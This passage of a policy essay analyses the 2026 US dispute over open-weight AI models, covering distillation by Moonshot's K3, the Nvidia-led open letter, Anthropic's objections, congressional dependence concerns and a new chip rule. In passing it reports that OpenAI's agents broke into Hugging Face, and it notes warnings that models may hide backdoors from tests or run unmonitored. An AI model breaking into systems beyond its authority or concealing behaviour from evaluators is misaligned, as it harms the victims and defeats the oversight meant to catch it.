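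Distillation hurts the business of the company whose model is copied, but it should also trouble people who fear misuse. They have mostly argued for keeping capable models behind a service that the developer controls. If competitors can copy much of a model's ability through that service and then publish the result, controlling the weights gives less protection than it appears to. In 2024 Withers feared what Chinese developers would learn from published American weights, but now they seemed to be learning from closed models.

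In an April memo to federal agencies, Kratsios had also warned that developers who copy American models can strip out the safeguards. But the administration's statements in July were mostly about theft. It defended open weights and ordinary distillation, and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the options included sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans can't supply without a licence.

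On the reading test, these statements are clear about the harm, the culprit and the remedy. They give no baseline, such as how good K3 would have been without copying, and don't specify what evidence would change the officials' minds. The government's own testing did not make K3 look like a new danger either. On 23 July the American and British testing institutes reported that its cyber abilities were significantly below those of other leading models, though their test did not cover biology.

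### The open letter of July 2026

The next day 25 companies and other organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and Palantir. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. By 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was the only leading American developer missing from it.

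The signatories described concentration more fully than any other danger. They argued that a few closed models create "single points of failure", weaken competition and leave critical technology with a handful of providers. They also argued that many researchers can examine open models and help repair them.

The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of published weights and people can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's staff had just used Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The argument works best for hacking, where defenders can use a model to find and repair the same holes that attackers would exploit. The signatories didn't discuss biological weapons.

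They asked for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests that proof of harm might change their minds, but they didn't say how much harm or who would have to prove it. As NTIA had recognised, the proof may come only after a model is released.

The signatories did not mention China or Moonshot, although K3 had set off the dispute. They wrote that open weights give Americans control over technology they rely on. A company does control a copy on its own servers, whoever trained the model, but it still depends on the developer for the next version.

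In *Open letters about AI development*, Simon Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban on safety grounds. Two of the letter's paragraphs answer safety objections, while one deals with distillation, the subject of the White House's complaint. The signatories and the White House were fairly close on distillation. The signatories defended it as a normal technique but accepted that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models were a legitimate concern, and they wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies.

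The letter doesn't discuss misalignment, which is surprising because OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which would cover such an incident, but they used this to argue against relying on closed models. They didn't ask what would happen if strangers ran a model like that with no one monitoring it.

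### Why Anthropic didn't sign

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights, described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good, and then set out two fears.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thought it didn't matter whether such a government published the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Like the letter's signatories, he feared concentrated power, but in the hands of a state rather than companies.

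His second fear was that criminals would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models "may have serious alignment problems". He thought open weights could increase these risks, wherever the models came from, because developers can hardly monitor or recall them. Among the main texts in this round, only his clearly mentions misalignment.

Amodei proposed three measures:

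- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- act against industrial-scale distillation
- test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and help competition in at least some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to decide the question, whereas the signatories did not say what evidence would settle it.

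He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his second fear, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. That argument holds for misuse but not for misaligned models, the other half of the fear. A legitimate business could be the careless host that MIRI described to NTIA, so a ban might reduce the danger from a misaligned model. It might still be a poor remedy, since it wouldn't apply to hosts outside the United States.

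Critics thought Anthropic had a commercial motive. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reported the investor Bill Gurley's view that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy, and noted that Moonshot had allegedly copied from Anthropic. *Cui Bono* pointed out that limits on chips and distillation would protect what the company spends on training. Both points are fair, but mandatory tests would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, and the ban that Anthropic rejected would have removed some of its cheapest competition.

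The Next Web also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because in June Anthropic had used marginal risk to argue against the order that led it to suspend Fable 5. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still switch off. But if marginal risk was the right test for Fable 5, it's the right test for K3 too, and the cyber results of 23 July suggest that K3 added little cyber risk.

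### Dependence on Chinese models

In Congress the main concern was dependence. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on their seven-month inquiry. In its foreword, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

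The inquiry found that American businesses already used Chinese open models widely, and that no American open model could match them on price and performance. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. DoorDash, which had signed the July letter, used several families of Chinese models.

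The comparison with Huawei works for the cost of replacing something a business has built on. It works less well in other respects, because a company can run downloaded weights on computers with no connection to China, and Moonshot can't switch them off. But Moonshot can change the terms for its next model. K3's licence already sets extra terms for large companies that sell access to models, and the committees found that Chinese developers had begun trying to make money from their open models.

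They also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. That wording covers both deliberately planted backdoors, which are a danger from a rival state, and unintended faults, which are closer to misalignment.

Four concerns therefore ran through the dispute, and no single measure addresses them all.

| Concern | What goes wrong | Does it matter that the weights are public? | Measure that fits it |
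|---|---|---|---|
| Rival-state use | China's army or police use powerful AI | Hardly, since they could use a secret model | Limits on chips and computing power |
| Commercial injury | A company copies a closed model and undercuts its developer | Somewhat, since anyone can then have the copy | Account bans, lawsuits, sanctions |
| Misuse | A criminal uses the model in an attack | Yes | Tests before release |
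| Dependence | Businesses build on models whose supplier may later charge more or stop publishing | It helps, since users keep the copies they have | Good open models from other suppliers |

The ban Trump threatened would reduce dependence and perhaps punish copying, but it would not affect the Chinese army's models, and criminals would ignore it. Amodei and the signatories reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

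### Who changed position, and why

Several companies had taken a different line two years earlier.

| Company | Position in 2024 | What it did in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Valued its control over access, and wanted risk assessments for the costliest models | Published gpt-oss in August 2025 and signed the letter in July 2026 |
| Google | Expected a strong presumption against publishing some future models | Signed the letter |
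| Meta | Said openness makes products safer and markets larger | Kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, signed the letter, and published Muse Glimmer in August |
| Anthropic | Named misuse and destructive autonomous systems, and didn't discuss open weights | Opposed a ban and asked for tests of open and closed models |

OpenAI's shift toward open weights began with DeepSeek. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, he said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Both remarks are about competition and influence. Evidence also played a part in the gpt-oss release, since OpenAI first tried to make the model dangerous and concluded that publishing it would add little risk.

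It's harder to believe that evidence led OpenAI to sign the letter. The company hadn't signed on the Friday, when Altman said he was "glad to see this" and wanted America to win with both open and proprietary models. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* also quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that "having more models, more usage, that is a good thing". Neither man mentioned the defences that OpenAI had told NTIA it wanted to build before dangerous abilities spread. OpenAI also had only a weekend to learn anything new about misuse before it signed.

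In 2024 OpenAI wanted developers to assess dangers in advance. The letter it later signed leaves room for some protections, so signing didn't strictly contradict that view, but the signatories wanted protections tied to harms already demonstrated.

The list of signatories doesn't explain Google's decision. Google sells computing power as well as closed models, so it can profit when customers run open ones, but it had the same interest in 2024. It may not have wanted to be alone with Anthropic. Google could also say that it objects only to a ban and still expects to withhold some future models.

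Meta moved both toward and away from open weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta could publish weights because its business wasn't selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights, though it said it planned to open later versions. The model was available through Meta's own app and website, and to selected partners through an API. Muse Glimmer followed in August, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. He gave safety as his reason for caution, but keeping the flagship closed also stops competitors from building on it.

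Nvidia's interest is the most obvious, because open models give more companies a reason to buy chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, speed up innovation and "enable sovereignty" (Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). In September Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open. The leading supplier of AI chips would then own the best-known site for sharing open models, which is awkward for people who support open weights because they fear concentration.

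Companies' market positions explain the timing of these changes better than the evidence does. K3 threatened companies that sell closed models, but a ban would have hurt the many more companies that use or host open ones. A commercial motive doesn't make the arguments wrong, and some signatories, such as Mozilla and Hugging Face, had made them long before K3.

### What the government had decided by December 2026

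According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. A bill to authorise sanctions for distillation had advanced in a House committee in April. Another, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill had a similar rule for the Defense Department. That rule also covered models substantially derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning or distillation. SB 1047 had also treated fine-tuned copies as derivatives, but it did so to hold the original developer responsible, whereas the Senate's rule would put the burden on whoever builds on the model.

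The House inquiry's 12 recommendations went further, and included removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They aren't law.

The administration's main new rule concerned computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in mid-November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide covered chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power.

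National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, while training a leading model takes many thousands. Some operators that already provide such computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

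Congress was preparing to go further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final defence bill, but neither house had yet passed that bill.

The rule applies whether or not a company publishes its weights, so it matches Amodei's first fear more closely than anything in the letter does. It may still affect open models more than a ban on publishing American ones would have. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of that capacity could delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

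Delays would give defenders more time, which OpenAI asked for in 2024. They would also leave businesses with fewer alternatives to American closed models, unless American developers published competitive open models. The start-up Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open model, Beam, in October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.
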